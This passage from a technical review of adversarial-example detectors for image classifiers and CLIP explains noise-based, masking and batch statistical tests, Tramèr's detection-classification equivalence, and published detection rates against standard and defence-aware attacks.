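(Many networks are piecewise linear, so the second derivatives stand for curvature averaged over distances similar to the size of the noise.)

The sum runs over every pixel direction, so slight curvature in each one can add up to a large effect. If the second derivative is 1 in each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 directions, moving 0.1 in any one of them adds only 0.005 logits through curvature, too little to notice in a two-dimensional slice. But noise with σ = 0.05 moves the input in all of them at once and raises the average difference by 3.8 logits.

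On this reading, an attacked image sits near a narrow peak in the wrong class's lead, so a step in almost any direction lowers that lead. Roth and colleagues found a similar pattern when they averaged the probability of the original class over planes that each contained the attack direction and a random direction perpendicular to it. The attacked image lay inside what they call an adversarial cone, with the original class on either side.

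When Roth and colleagues added small to moderate noise to attacked images, the probability of the original class rose faster than that of any other candidate, but it never became the highest. The noise therefore helps identify the original class but doesn't make the network predict it, so the test compares logits instead of classifying a noisy copy.

They also point out that an attacked image is far closer to its original than to any other image. For PGD with a limit of 8/255, the distance to the original averaged 7.5% of the distance to the nearest other training or test image. This closeness makes a drift towards the original class plausible, but it does not distinguish attacks from noise, since a noisy image is just as close to its original.

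### Detection rates against standard attacks

Roth and colleagues tested the detector on 20-step PGD attacks with perturbations of at most 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet. They chose the smallest limits at which nearly every attack succeeded.

| Dataset and network | Clean images flagged | Attacked images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 0.2% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10, seven-layer network | 0.8% | 95.0% |
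| CIFAR-10, four-layer network | 1.4% | 93.8% |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 1.9% | 99.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 0.8% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.6% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet, VGG-11 | 0.5% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.3% | 99.9% |

The low false positive rates matter as much as the high detection rates. If one image in 1,000 is an attack, the wide ResNet's detector raises about two false alarms for each correct alarm, compared with more than fifty for the detector in the earlier example, which had a 5% false positive rate.

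The correction also raised the wide ResNet's accuracy on attacked images from 2.6% to 92.7%, while its accuracy on clean images fell only from 96.2% to 96.0%. An adversarially trained version of the same network reached 55.2% on attacked images and 87.3% on clean ones.

The results did not depend much on the details of PGD. The detection rate stayed nearly constant between 10 and 1,000 steps, and on the seven-layer network the detector caught 96.1% of L2-limited PGD attacks, with a false positive rate of 1.0%. It caught 91.6% of Carlini–Wagner attacks, but with a false positive rate of 4.8%. Roth and colleagues also weakened PGD by deleting random entries from each perturbation. Weaker attacks were harder to detect, but they also fooled the network less often, and the accuracy of the corrected predictions held up at all attack strengths tested.

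These false positive rates come from clean images only. Roth and colleagues did not report how often the detector flags images with Gaussian noise of the same size as the attack. Their measurements suggest it would flag such images less often than attacked ones, because noise moves the activations less and in no particular direction. But a noisy image that the network misclassifies might well drift back towards its original class too, so the detector could flag it even though it was not attacked.

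The detector was also tested against an attacker who knew about it and optimised the perturbation over 100 noisy copies of the image, using the same noise as the defender. On the wide ResNet, detection fell from 99.1% to 71.4%, at a false positive rate of 4.5%. It would have fallen further with the original thresholds, because those used in this test flagged images more readily. If one image in 1,000 were attacked, fewer than 2% of the flagged images would be attacks. The corrected predictions were right for 56.0% of attacked images.

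Roth and colleagues considered these detection rates remarkably high against a defence-aware attack, and compared them favourably with Carlini and Wagner's defence-aware test of the dropout detector. The comparison is reliable only if the attacks in both tests were strong, because a high detection rate can come from a strong detector or from an attacker who optimised the wrong objective.

### Noise when the attack goes deeper

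Two other detectors from 2019 also measure the response to Gaussian noise, and both had to deal with attacks that go well past the boundary. Huang, Wang and Wang, in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Detection by Random Perturbations*, use only the network's output probabilities. If $p(x)$ is the probability of the predicted class, and $p(x+\eta)$ is the probability of that same class after adding noise, the score is the relative loss of confidence:

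$$r = \frac{p(x) - p(x+\eta)}{p(x)}$$

They repeat this for about 50 draws and summarise the results with 17 quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile in steps of five. They then use a support vector machine, trained on clean and attacked images, to determine whether to flag the image. The defender needs no access to the network's inner layers, so the method can work with any classifier that outputs probabilities.

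Huang and colleagues also calculate how much noise to use. An attacked image cannot be farther from the boundary than the length of its perturbation, because the perturbation moved it across. If the boundary is flat, a single draw of noise moves an image at distance δ back across with probability $\Phi(-\delta/\sigma)$. Once this probability reaches 1/m, the chance that at least one of m draws does so is at least 63%. For 50 draws, this requires δ ≤ 2.05σ, so noise with σ = 0.05 should be enough for perturbations up to a length of about 0.10. On CIFAR-10, detection held up to about that length and then declined roughly in proportion.

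This is a worst case, since many attacks stop just past the boundary. In Huang and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 test, the Carlini–Wagner perturbations averaged only 0.29 in length, yet the detector caught 98.7% of them at a false positive rate of 5%. They had first retrained the classifier on noisy images, which lowered its ordinary accuracy by one to three percentage points. Without the retraining, the detector caught about 77%. Part of its performance therefore comes from making the classifier more stable on clean images. The retraining should also help with images that arrive noisy, but they don't report testing this.

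Relative confidence barely reflects a drift in the logits when the network is very confident, a weakness that Roth and colleagues' logit differences avoid. With two classes, a fall in the lead from 1 logit to 0 reduces confidence from 73% to 50%, so r is 0.32. A fall from 5 logits to 4 reduces it from 99.3% to 98.2%, so r is only 0.01.

The experiments support this. When Huang and colleagues raised the average confidence of Carlini–Wagner attacks on CIFAR-10 from 0.73 to 0.97, a detector trained on BIM caught 83.7% of them, down from 95%. On MNIST, the detector still caught 95.6% of attacks that took its score into account. The researchers note that the detector's randomness made their estimates of the score's gradient unreliable, so the high detection rate may reflect a weak attack more than a strong detector.

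Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, accept that noise alone cannot catch attacks that go deep enough, and they add a criterion that such attacks should fail. It uses the fact that clean images are easy to attack. Their detector accepts an image only if it passes both of these checks:

- Gaussian noise changes the predicted probabilities only slightly.
- A gradient-based attack, run by the defender, needs few steps to change the prediction.

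An adversarial image just past the boundary tends to fail the noise check. One deep inside the wrong class resists noise, but the defender's attack needs many steps to move it out. Clean images usually pass both checks, because a boundary is close enough for the defender's attack to reach in a few steps, but random noise almost never pushes them across it. The distances Roth and colleagues measured fit this reasoning, although the gap between 0.27 and 0.37 is small.

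Yu and colleagues tested both checks on ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-101, against an attacker with full knowledge of the checks. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.1, or about 25 brightness levels, which often leaves visible distortion. The table shows the share of PGD attacks detected when each detector flags 20% of clean images. The columns differ only in the step size of the attacker's optimiser.

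| Check | Step size 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 58.5% | 13.2% | 6.6% |
| Steps to reach a random other class | 20.5% | 64.9% | 72.4% |
| All checks combined | 49.4% | 49.0% | 61.2% |

The attacker could evade either check but did badly on the other, and the combined detector always caught at least 49% of attacks at a false positive rate of 20%. This is good evidence that the two requirements conflict, at least for the attacks that Yu and colleagues tried. But a detector that rejects one clean photograph in five and can still miss half the attacks has few uses, and at a false positive rate of 10% it caught as few as 26.4%.

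The detector did far better against attackers who were unaware of it. When attacks could change each pixel value by at most 0.03, it caught about 98% of them at a false positive rate of 5%.

The detector did worse on CIFAR-10, where its lowest detection rate was 37.4% at a false positive rate of 20%. Yu and colleagues explain that their CIFAR-10 network tolerated noise only up to σ = 0.01, compared with 0.1 for the ImageNet network, and that clean images with fewer pixels lie farther from the boundary. Both of the detector's assumptions are therefore weaker on CIFAR-10, and Yu and colleagues advise against using it in such cases. The detector is also slow, taking about five seconds for a clean image, because the defender has to attack every incoming image.

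### Masks in place of noise

*Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, But Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a mask instead of noise, sliding a small dark square across the image and running the classifier at each position. It averages the entropy of the predicted probabilities over all positions and flags the image if the average exceeds a threshold, by default 0.1 bits. This is a demanding standard for a clean image, since a confidence of 98.7% already gives an entropy of 0.1 bits when only two classes have non-negligible probability.

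Li and colleagues tested ten attacks on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 that classifies 96% of clean images correctly. The best detection accuracy, over equal numbers of clean and attacked images, was 96.5% on JSMA with a 3 by 3 pixel mask. The table shows results for five attacks with a 7 by 7 mask, which worked best overall. The share of clean images flagged was calculated from the published precision and recall.

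| Attack | Attacked images flagged | Clean images flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 97% | 5% | 96.0% |
| DeepFool | 95% | 15% | 90.0% |
| FGSM | 93% | 22% | 85.5% |
| PGD | 75% | 23% | 76.0% |
| BIM | 81% | 56% | 62.5% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the detector is only slightly useful against BIM. Li and colleagues also tried several thresholds for each attack and reported the best result, so a defender who does not know which attack to expect would do somewhat worse.

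As with dropout uncertainty, attacks that stop near the decision boundary are easy to detect, while BIM and PGD produce images that score much like clean ones. This is expected, because the score measures entropy rather than how much the mask changes it. An image with an entropy of 0.3 bits at every mask position would exceed the threshold even if the mask had no effect. The detector therefore combines ordinary predictive entropy with sensitivity to masking, and the experiments don't show how much the masking adds.

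For the same reason, the detector depends heavily on the classifier. With a ResNet-18 that classified only 80.8% of images correctly, detection accuracy fell to 62% for PGD and 52% for BIM, probably because many clean images also had high entropy. Gaussian noise that made the network less certain could presumably have the same effect, but Li and colleagues did not test the detector on noisy images or on attacks designed with knowledge of the defence.

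They report that the detector handles PGD better than adversarial training, with a success rate of 76% compared with about 47%. These rates aren't directly comparable, because an adversarially trained network has to classify the object in an attacked image correctly, while the detector only has to separate attacked images from clean ones, a task on which random guessing scores 50%.

### A robust detector would yield a robust classifier

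Noise tests work well on the attacks that researchers usually run, but not all adversarial examples are sensitive to noise. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found this when they re-evaluated the detectors of Roth et al. and Yu et al. in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that a detector that works against every attack would also solve the seemingly harder problem of classifying attacked images correctly, which is a reason to expect difficulties with any detector that seems to work that well.

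The theorem treats the classifier and its detector as one system, which either names a class or rejects the input. The system is robust at distance ε on a clean image x if it labels x correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every input within ε of x. Requiring a correct label on x rules out a system that rejects everything.

From this system, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects. Given an input x′, it works as follows:

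1. Run the detector system on x′. If it names a class, return that class.
2. If it rejects x′, search all inputs within ε/2 of x′ for one that it accepts, and return the class it gives to that input.
3. If there is no such input, return a random class.

This classifier is correct on every input within ε/2 of x. Suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε/2, to x′. If the system accepts x′, its label is correct, because x′ is within ε of x. If the system rejects x′, the search succeeds, because the system accepts the clean image x, which is within ε/2 of x′. Any accepted input the search finds is within ε/2 of x′, and therefore within ε of x, where every accepted input has the correct label.

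A one-dimensional example shows why the distance has to be halved. A clean picture of a cat is at position 0, and ε = 4. The system outputs "cat" up to position 1, rejects everything from 1 to 4, and outputs "dog" beyond 4. If an attacker moves the picture to position 2, the search covers positions 0 to 4 and can only find "cat". If the attacker moves it to position 3, the search covers 1 to 5 and may find "dog".

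Error-correcting codes have the same property. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111. The receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because it takes three flips to turn one valid message into the other. But the receiver can correct only one flip, by choosing the nearer valid message. In Tramèr's construction, the clean image corresponds to the valid message and the attacker's perturbation corresponds to the error.

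The argument also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects any input within ε/2 of another input that the classifier labels differently. It therefore also rejects clean images that lie too close to a decision boundary, so its accuracy on clean images is only as high as the original classifier's accuracy under attack.

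Neither construction is practical, because searching every image within ε/2 of a given one, in thousands of dimensions, is infeasible for a neural network. But the slow classifier needs only more computation when an image arrives, not extra training data or retraining. Tramèr argues that computation is probably not what limits robust classifiers at present. On CIFAR-10, for example, adversarial training already reaches 100% accuracy on attacked *training* images, and the difficulty is generalising to new ones, which seems to require more data. If so, a detector that implies a much more robust classifier than anyone has built should be as surprising as the classifier itself.

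### Checking published detection claims

To apply the theorem, Tramèr has to turn a detector's published results into a robust accuracy. A system can fail on an image in three ways: the classifier gets the clean image wrong, the detector flags the clean image, or the detector misses the attack. Adding the three rates gives an upper limit on failures, so

$$\text{robust accuracy at } \varepsilon \;\ge\; 1 - (\text{test error} + \text{false positive rate} + \text{missed attacks})$$

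For Roth and colleagues' wide ResNet under standard PGD, the three rates are 3.8%, 0.2% and 0.9%, so its robust accuracy is at least 95.1% at 8/255. If this held for every possible attack, it would imply that a slow classifier with 95.1% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists. The best classifier Tramèr lists for that distance, trained without extra data, achieved 79%. The headline detection rate is therefore believable for standard PGD but very hard to believe for all attacks.

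The defence-aware results are more modest. For the seven-layer network, the rates are 6.2%, 2.8% and 24.5%, and subtracting these from 100% gives 66.5%. Tramèr lists Roth and colleagues' claim as at least 66%, below the 79% benchmark. The claim passes the check but could still be false, because the theorem only identifies claims that would imply a breakthrough. For Yu and colleagues' detector, the same calculation gives a claim of only about 6% on ImageNet at a limit of 0.1, assuming the network classifies about 77% of clean photographs correctly.

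Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the results implied a classifier more robust than the best then available, though none of the papers had claimed such an advance. The table shows three of the 14.

| Detector | Dataset and limit ε | Implied accuracy at ε/2 | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | MNIST, L2 of 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 of 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
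| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L∞ of 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

Some gaps were much larger. The results reported for one CIFAR-10 detector implied 75% accuracy at a distance where the best classifier reached 30%. Another detector was reported to be robust on MNIST to perturbations of length 8.9, which is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of a different class. An attacker allowed to make changes that large can replace one digit with another, so the claim cannot be right.

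Most of these papers tested a fixed set of attacks that ignored the detector. Tramèr treats their results as claims about the worst case, which is a stricter standard than some of the papers were meant to meet. The check does not show that a detector fails against the attacks its designers ran, so the detector may still be useful to a defender who expects only those attacks.

Certified defences can test the factor of two because their robustness is mathematically guaranteed. The best certified classifier that Tramèr considered was right on 39% of CIFAR-10 images at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. A certified detector achieved 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. The option to reject an input thus roughly doubled the size of attack that the system could handle at similar accuracy, as the theorem predicts.

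The theorem applies only to distance measures that obey the triangle inequality, so it doesn't cover attacks that replace a patch of the image when their size is measured by the number of adjacent pixels changed. The conclusion that strong claims are suspect also depends on the belief that extra computation cannot add much robustness, which Tramèr supports with evidence but does not prove.

More recent theory shows that this belief is not true in general. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) proves that for some generative tasks, a defence that does more computation after seeing the input is strictly stronger than any defence that publishes a fixed model. Tramèr's slow classifier also does its extra work after the input arrives, so the result is relevant. But the proof relies on several cryptographic assumptions and concerns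 specially constructed tasks, and it gives no reason to think that a few hundred noisy copies of a photograph would be enough.

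## Attacked images that noise moves less than clean ones in CLIP

Roth and colleagues' test works because noise disturbs attacked images in a way it does not disturb clean ones. But in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) found that weak noise can move CLIP's representation of an attacked image less than that of a clean one. They call such attacked images "falsely stable". A detector that flagged noise-sensitive images would therefore flag clean images before attacked ones, much as one that flags high dropout uncertainty does when BIM runs well past the decision boundary.

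CLIP consists of two networks trained together on 400 million image-caption pairs. One turns an image into a list of numbers, its feature vector, and the other turns a text into a vector in the same space. To classify a photograph, the user writes a caption for each possible class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP chooses the caption whose vector is closest in direction to the image's. An attacker can use PGD to change the image until a wrong caption is the closest.

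### How far noise moves an image

Xing and colleagues measure the movement, or drift, of an image x under random noise n as

$$\tau = \frac{\|f(x+n) - f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|}$$

where f(x) is the image's feature vector. A value of 0.2 means that the noise moved the vector by a fifth of its length. The measure ignores whether the predicted class changed.

The noise is uniform instead of Gaussian, so each pixel value changes by a random amount between −ε and ε. The root-mean-square change is ε/√3, so noise with ε = 4/255 has an L2 norm at least 2.3 times that of an attack with ε = 1/255.

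Xing and colleagues averaged τ over 100 random images from each of 16 datasets, including CIFAR-10, ImageNet and satellite photographs. The attacks used PGD with a limit of 1/255. Under noise of up to 1/255 or 4/255, attacked images drifted unusually little. Under stronger noise, their drift rose disproportionately, while that of clean images rose more steadily.

### Using low drift to decide which images to correct

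The defence flags images whose drift is too *low*, then tries to undo the attack:

1. Add uniform noise of up to 4/255 to the incoming image and calculate τ.
2. If τ is at least 0.2, classify the noisy image.
3. If τ is below 0.2, run a "counterattack". This uses PGD to find a change of at most 4/255 that moves the feature vector as far as possible from its starting point.
4. Take a weighted average of the initial noise and the perturbation after each step, add it to the image and classify the result.

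With two steps, the last perturbation has 87% of the weight. The counterattack does not need to know the correct class, but this is also a weakness. *ATAC* (2025), a later defence for CLIP, points out that moving away from the attacked features does not necessarily mean moving towards the right ones.

The table gives average accuracy over the 16 datasets under ten-step PGD. The attacker knew CLIP's weights but not the defence.

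| Defence | Clean | Attack of 1/255 | Attack of 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| Random noise of up to 4/255 | 61.6% | 3.9% | 0.1% |
| Thresholded counterattack, two steps | 59.8% | 39.2% | – |
| Thresholded counterattack, five steps | 56.0% | – | 20.6% |

These are accuracies after correction, not detection rates. Xing and colleagues plot the drift values without listing them, but the supplement to *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* reports the effect of changing the threshold for the two-step version and attacks of 1/255. This effect gives some idea of how well drift separates attacked images from clean ones.

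| Run the counterattack if τ is below | Attacked accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.6% | 61.6% |
| 0.10 | 18.1% | 61.5% |
| 0.15 | 31.8% | 61.0% |
| 0.20 | 39.2% | 59.8% |
| 0.30 | 43.9% | 54.2% |
| 0.40 | 44.5% | 47.8% |

Raising the threshold from its lowest to its highest value increased accuracy on attacked images by 40 points. At a threshold of 0.2, about 87% of that gain had appeared, but only about 14% of the loss in clean accuracy. Most of the attacked images that the counterattack could rescue therefore had lower drift than most of the clean images it would have harmed. This is good evidence that false stability occurs in this model under this attack.

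But the averages hide large differences between datasets. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 81.18% both with the defence and with noise alone, so the rule probably flagged almost no clean images. Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 increased attacked accuracy from 28.8% to 52.4%, so the rule also missed many attacked images at 0.2. On ImageNet, the same increase added only 2.5 points to attacked accuracy, so 0.2 was already high enough to catch most attacks. But clean accuracy fell from 59.7% to 49.4%. The supplement attributes this drop to the lower drift of clean ImageNet images, which makes more of them look falsely stable.

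### Stronger noise reverses the order

*Beyond False Stability* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) measured drift over a wider range of noise levels. Its main model was a larger CLIP trained on a different collection of images, and the attack was 100-step PGD. Under weak noise, attacked images again drifted slightly less than clean ones. Under stronger noise, they drifted much more.

The crossing appeared with both uniform and Gaussian noise, for attacks of 1/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and in the original CLIP model of the same size. Strong geometric and colour changes also moved attacked images further than clean ones.

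This allowed Malik, Naseer and Khan to replace the rule that triggers the counterattack. The best version of the original rule used noise of up to 2/255 and flagged images with drift below 0.2. Their rule used noise of up to 24/255 and flagged images with drift *above* 0.85. The table gives averages over eight datasets, with attacks of 4/255.

| When the counterattack runs | Clean images flagged | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
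|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 76.1% | 0.01% |
| Always | 100% | 21.3% | 70.9% |
| Low drift under weak noise | over 25% | 61.7% | 69.7% |
| High drift under strong noise | about 10% | 73.2% | 69.6% |

Both rules kept nearly all of the benefit on attacked images, so they differed mainly in false positives. The stronger noise was at least 3.5 times the size of the attack, so a test using only noise of the attack's size would have missed the clearer signal.

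### Does maximising the loss settle an image in a flat region?

Xing and colleagues explain false stability with a first-order approximation. For small enough noise, the network is roughly linear around the image, so the features move by J(x)n, where the matrix J(x) contains the derivative of every feature with respect to every pixel value. For uniform noise of up to ε, the average squared movement is

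$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J(x)\,n\|^2 = \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}\sum_{i,j}\left(\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

If an attacked image moves half as far as a clean one, its squared derivatives must add up to a quarter as much.

The proposed explanation is that PGD leaves the image in a region where small changes have little effect on its features. PGD repeatedly follows the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so by the end it has already exploited the direction to which the features respond most strongly. Random noise has only a tiny component along that direction.

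This argument is incomplete. Noise also has only a tiny component along the steepest direction at a clean image, so that alone cannot explain why noise moves attacked images less. Even if PGD reached a true maximum of the loss, where the gradient is zero, this would constrain only one combination of the features' derivatives, while the drift depends on all of them.

Attacks could also lower τ by lengthening the feature vector, without making the image more stable. Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence against this in *ReACT-CLIP*. They scaled every feature vector to length 1 before measuring drift and still observed false stability under weak noise.

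The reversal under stronger noise is consistent with attacked images lying in a flat region that is also small. Near a narrow peak in the loss, a short step has little effect, but a longer one leaves the peak. This could also reconcile the result with Roth and colleagues' finding that noise shifts attacked images back towards their original class. Malik, Naseer and Khan found that adding uniform noise of up to 48/255 to every image raised accuracy on attacked images from 0.01% to 60.5%. As the noise increased, the features of attacked images also moved closer to those of noisy clean images.

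The same crossing appeared when the attack ignored the captions and only pushed the image's features away from their original values, so it does not depend on maximising the classification loss. In two versions of CLIP with adversarial training, clean and attacked images drifted by similar amounts at every noise level. Malik, Naseer and Khan take this as support for their view that attacks on ordinary CLIP leave images in fragile, isolated regions. But adversarial training changes much else about a model, including its sensitivity to noise, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. The evidence that attacked images lie in a small region of low sensitivity is stronger than the evidence for why they end up there.

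The first-order formula also has a limited range. It predicts that drift grows in proportion to the noise, so raising σ from 0.02 to 0.05 should increase drift by 150%. In *ReACT-CLIP*, drift increased by less than 35% for most clean images. The approximation may still be reasonable for the weak noise in Xing and colleagues' rule, which has a standard deviation of only about 0.009, but it fails at the noise levels where the order reverses.

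### The same threshold on other models and attacks

In *TTP*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested the original rule on three sizes of CLIP, using 100-step PGD with a limit of 4/255. With the threshold still at 0.2, the defended models' accuracy on attacked images was 6.8%, 4.5% and 4.3%. They attribute this low accuracy mainly to the rule failing to detect strong attacks, and found that its detection accuracy varied widely between datasets and models. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) also identifies the noise-based rule as a weakness under strong attacks.

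Other researchers got very different results for the same attack size and number of steps. *ReACT-CLIP* reports 31.3% on the smallest of the three models, averaged over a different selection of datasets, while Malik, Naseer and Khan's figure for the larger model was 69.7%. Part of the gap may come from the weaker noise they used to measure drift. Halving the noise lowers τ, so more images of both kinds fall below a fixed threshold of 0.2. This would help explain why their version caught nearly all the useful cases but also flagged over a quarter of clean images.

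Li, Pang and colleagues' detector pads each image with a plain 32-pixel border instead of adding noise. It flags an image if the cosine similarity between the image's feature vectors before and after padding is 0.8 or less. Padding hardly changed the features of clean images but substantially changed those of attacked images. Detection accuracy averaged 98.5% with a black border. *Self-Calibrated Consistency can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models* likewise describes attacks on CLIP as vulnerable to changes of view. Attacked images are therefore not stable in general, and their low drift seems specific to weak noise.

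*ReACT-CLIP* examines a rule from Brahma and Biswas (2026), in *Defending CLIP via Noise-Induced Feature Dynamics for Training-Free, Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness*, that combines the two noise regimes. It measures drift under weak and strong noise, here with σ = 0.02 and σ = 0.05, and calculates the relative increase:

$$r = \frac{d_{\text{high}} - d_{\text{low}}}{d_{\text{low}}}$$

An attacked image should have a high r because weak noise moves it little and strong noise moves it much more. Suppose weak noise moves a clean image by 0.40 and an attacked one by 0.30, and strong noise moves the clean image by 0.50 and the attacked one by 0.60. Then r is 0.25 for the clean image and 1.0 for the attacked one.

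Malik, Aremu and colleagues added a second score, which measures how much the class probabilities change after mild rotation, blur, noise and colour changes. The table gives detection results for ten-step PGD attacks, averaged over 12 datasets.

| Rule | Clean images flagged | Attacks of 1/255 flagged | 4/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative increase in drift | 25.8% | 85.2% | 99.9% | 100% |
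| With change in class probabilities | 4.6% | 93.2% | 99.8% | 100% |

The weakest attacks were the hardest to detect, because their drift overlapped with that of clean images. The second score reduced this overlap considerably. The false positive rate of 4.6% was measured only on clean images, and images that already contain harmless noise might respond differently to both tests.

### Choosing which side of the threshold to flag

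A detector that makes the usual assumption that attacked images are more sensitive to noise could fail badly on CLIP. In Malik, Naseer and Khan's model, weak noise produced a drift below 0.2 for over a quarter of clean images and about 98% of the attacked images that the counterattack could rescue. Flagging images with drift above 0.2 would therefore reject up to three quarters of clean images and accept nearly all of those attacks. With noise of up to 24/255 on the same model, however, flagging high drift is the right choice.

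Adversarial training can make either choice useless. Xing and colleagues found that it reduced CLIP's sensitivity to noise by orders of magnitude, so a rule that flags drift below 0.2 could flag almost every clean image. When they applied their defence to adversarially trained models, they calculated the drift with the original CLIP.

In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) train a small classifier on both an image's stability under weak changes and its similarity to many general text prompts, rather than relying on one threshold. Such a classifier can learn whether high or low stability indicates an attack, but only for the models and attacks in its training data.

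Attackers who take the defence into account can remove most of the robustness that Xing and colleagues' method and *ATAC* provide. Even when attackers ignore the defence, a defender has to measure whether noise moves attacked images more or less than clean ones, and has to do so for each combination of model, attack and noise strength.

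## Testing batches of inputs for unusual spread and noise sensitivity

A detector that sets a threshold on single inputs has to assume either that attacks raise its score or that they lower it, and the results on dropout and CLIP show how badly the wrong assumption can fail. A test on a batch of inputs can avoid this choice by checking only whether the batch differs from a set of clean images. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) compare how widely the features of the two sets are spread and how those features vary when the defender adds Gaussian noise. Their test detected almost every batch of attacked images with only ten images per batch. But it responds to any difference that affects these two properties, and they did not try it on images that were noisy but not attacked.

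### Comparing two sets of images

A two-sample test checks whether a reference set X of n clean images and a batch Y of m incoming images could have come from the same distribution. The defender computes a statistic that is large when the sets differ. Two clean sets also differ a little by chance, so the defender needs a threshold.

A permutation test sets the threshold from the data. The defender pools the incoming and reference images, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recomputes the statistic. Zhou and colleagues repeat this 100 times and flag the batch if its real statistic is among the top 5% of the results. If the batch is clean, the real division is no different from a random one, so the false positive rate is at most 5%. This guarantee holds for any batch size, but it assumes that clean incoming images are independent draws from the same source as the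 reference set.

The usual statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It relies on a kernel k, a measure of similarity that equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The squared MMD adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between them:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

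If the sets come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, the true value is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so in principle MMD can detect any difference given enough data.

In their 2017 re-evaluation, Carlini and Wagner tried an MMD test that other researchers had proposed for detecting attacks. The test failed to detect their attack on MNIST with sets of 100 images, and on CIFAR-10 even with the whole test set of 10,000. They concluded that statistical tests would not detect adversarial examples without significant modification.

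In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020) argued that a Gaussian kernel on pixels measures similarity between images poorly, and that earlier maximum mean discrepancy tests had not tuned the kernel's width. Their test, SAMMD, compares activations from a late layer of the classifier as well as the pixels, because attacked and clean images differ more in that layer. It uses part of the incoming batch to tune the kernel for the highest estimated detection rate. With batches of 500 CIFAR-10 images, SAMMD detected attacks more often than the other tests they tried.

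Gao and colleagues also replaced the shuffling step with the wild bootstrap, a resampling method that allows for dependence between images. Shuffling assumes the images are independent, but an attacker might make several altered copies of one photograph. Zhou and colleagues returned to ordinary permutations, so their guarantee again holds only for independent images. Clean images can violate this assumption too. Fifty video frames of the same cat resemble one another far more than fifty random photographs do, so a test of spread could flag them even without an attack.

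### Spread of the features

SAMMD still needs fairly large batches, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to MMD's weak response to changes in spread. Their first statistic measures spread directly. Let f(y) be the activations of the layer before the output, and let ℓ be a Gaussian kernel on those activations. The spread of a batch of m images is one minus the average similarity between different images:

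$$\hat V(Y) = 1 - \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\ell\big(f(y_i), f(y_j)\big)$$

The variance discrepancy is the squared difference between the spreads of the two sets:

$$\text{VD} = \big(\hat V(X) - \hat V(Y)\big)^2$$

Because of the square, a batch can be flagged for being too spread out or too tightly clustered.

An invented example shows what VD adds. Suppose each image has a single feature. The clean values are −2, −1, 1 and 2, and the incoming values are −6, −3, 3 and 6, so both sets have a mean of 0. With the kernel exp(−(a − b)²/16), the average similarity is 0.694 within the clean set and 0.210 within the incoming set. The spreads are therefore 0.306 and 0.790, and VD is 0.235. The average similarity between the sets is 0.367, which makes the squared MMD 0.169.

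There are 35 ways to divide these eight values into two groups of four, few enough to check them all. The table shows the real division and two of the others.

| Division | VD | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −1, 1, 2 and −6, −3, 3, 6 (real) | 0.235 | 0.169 |
| −1, 1, 2, 3 and −6, −3, −2, 6 | 0.170 | 0.418 |
| 1, 2, 3, 6 and −6, −3, −2, −1 | 0 | 0.807 |

No other division has a VD as high as the real one, so the p-value is 1/35, or 2.9%, and a test at the 5% level flags the batch. Five other divisions have a higher MMD, so the p-value for MMD is 6/35, or 17%, and the test doesn't flag the batch. MMD does measure the difference in spread, since its value is well above zero. But it increases more when the sets lie in different places, so chance divisions of that kind raise its threshold. VD has the opposite weakness. In the last row, it is zero for two sets that don't overlap at all, because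 they are equally spread out.

### Variation under added noise

The second statistic tests how an image's features respond to noise. For each image x, the defender makes K noisy copies, computes their features and finds the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies across the copies and which features vary together:

$$\Sigma_x = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(f(x+\delta_k)-\bar f_x\big)\big(f(x+\delta_k)-\bar f_x\big)^\top, \qquad \delta_k \sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

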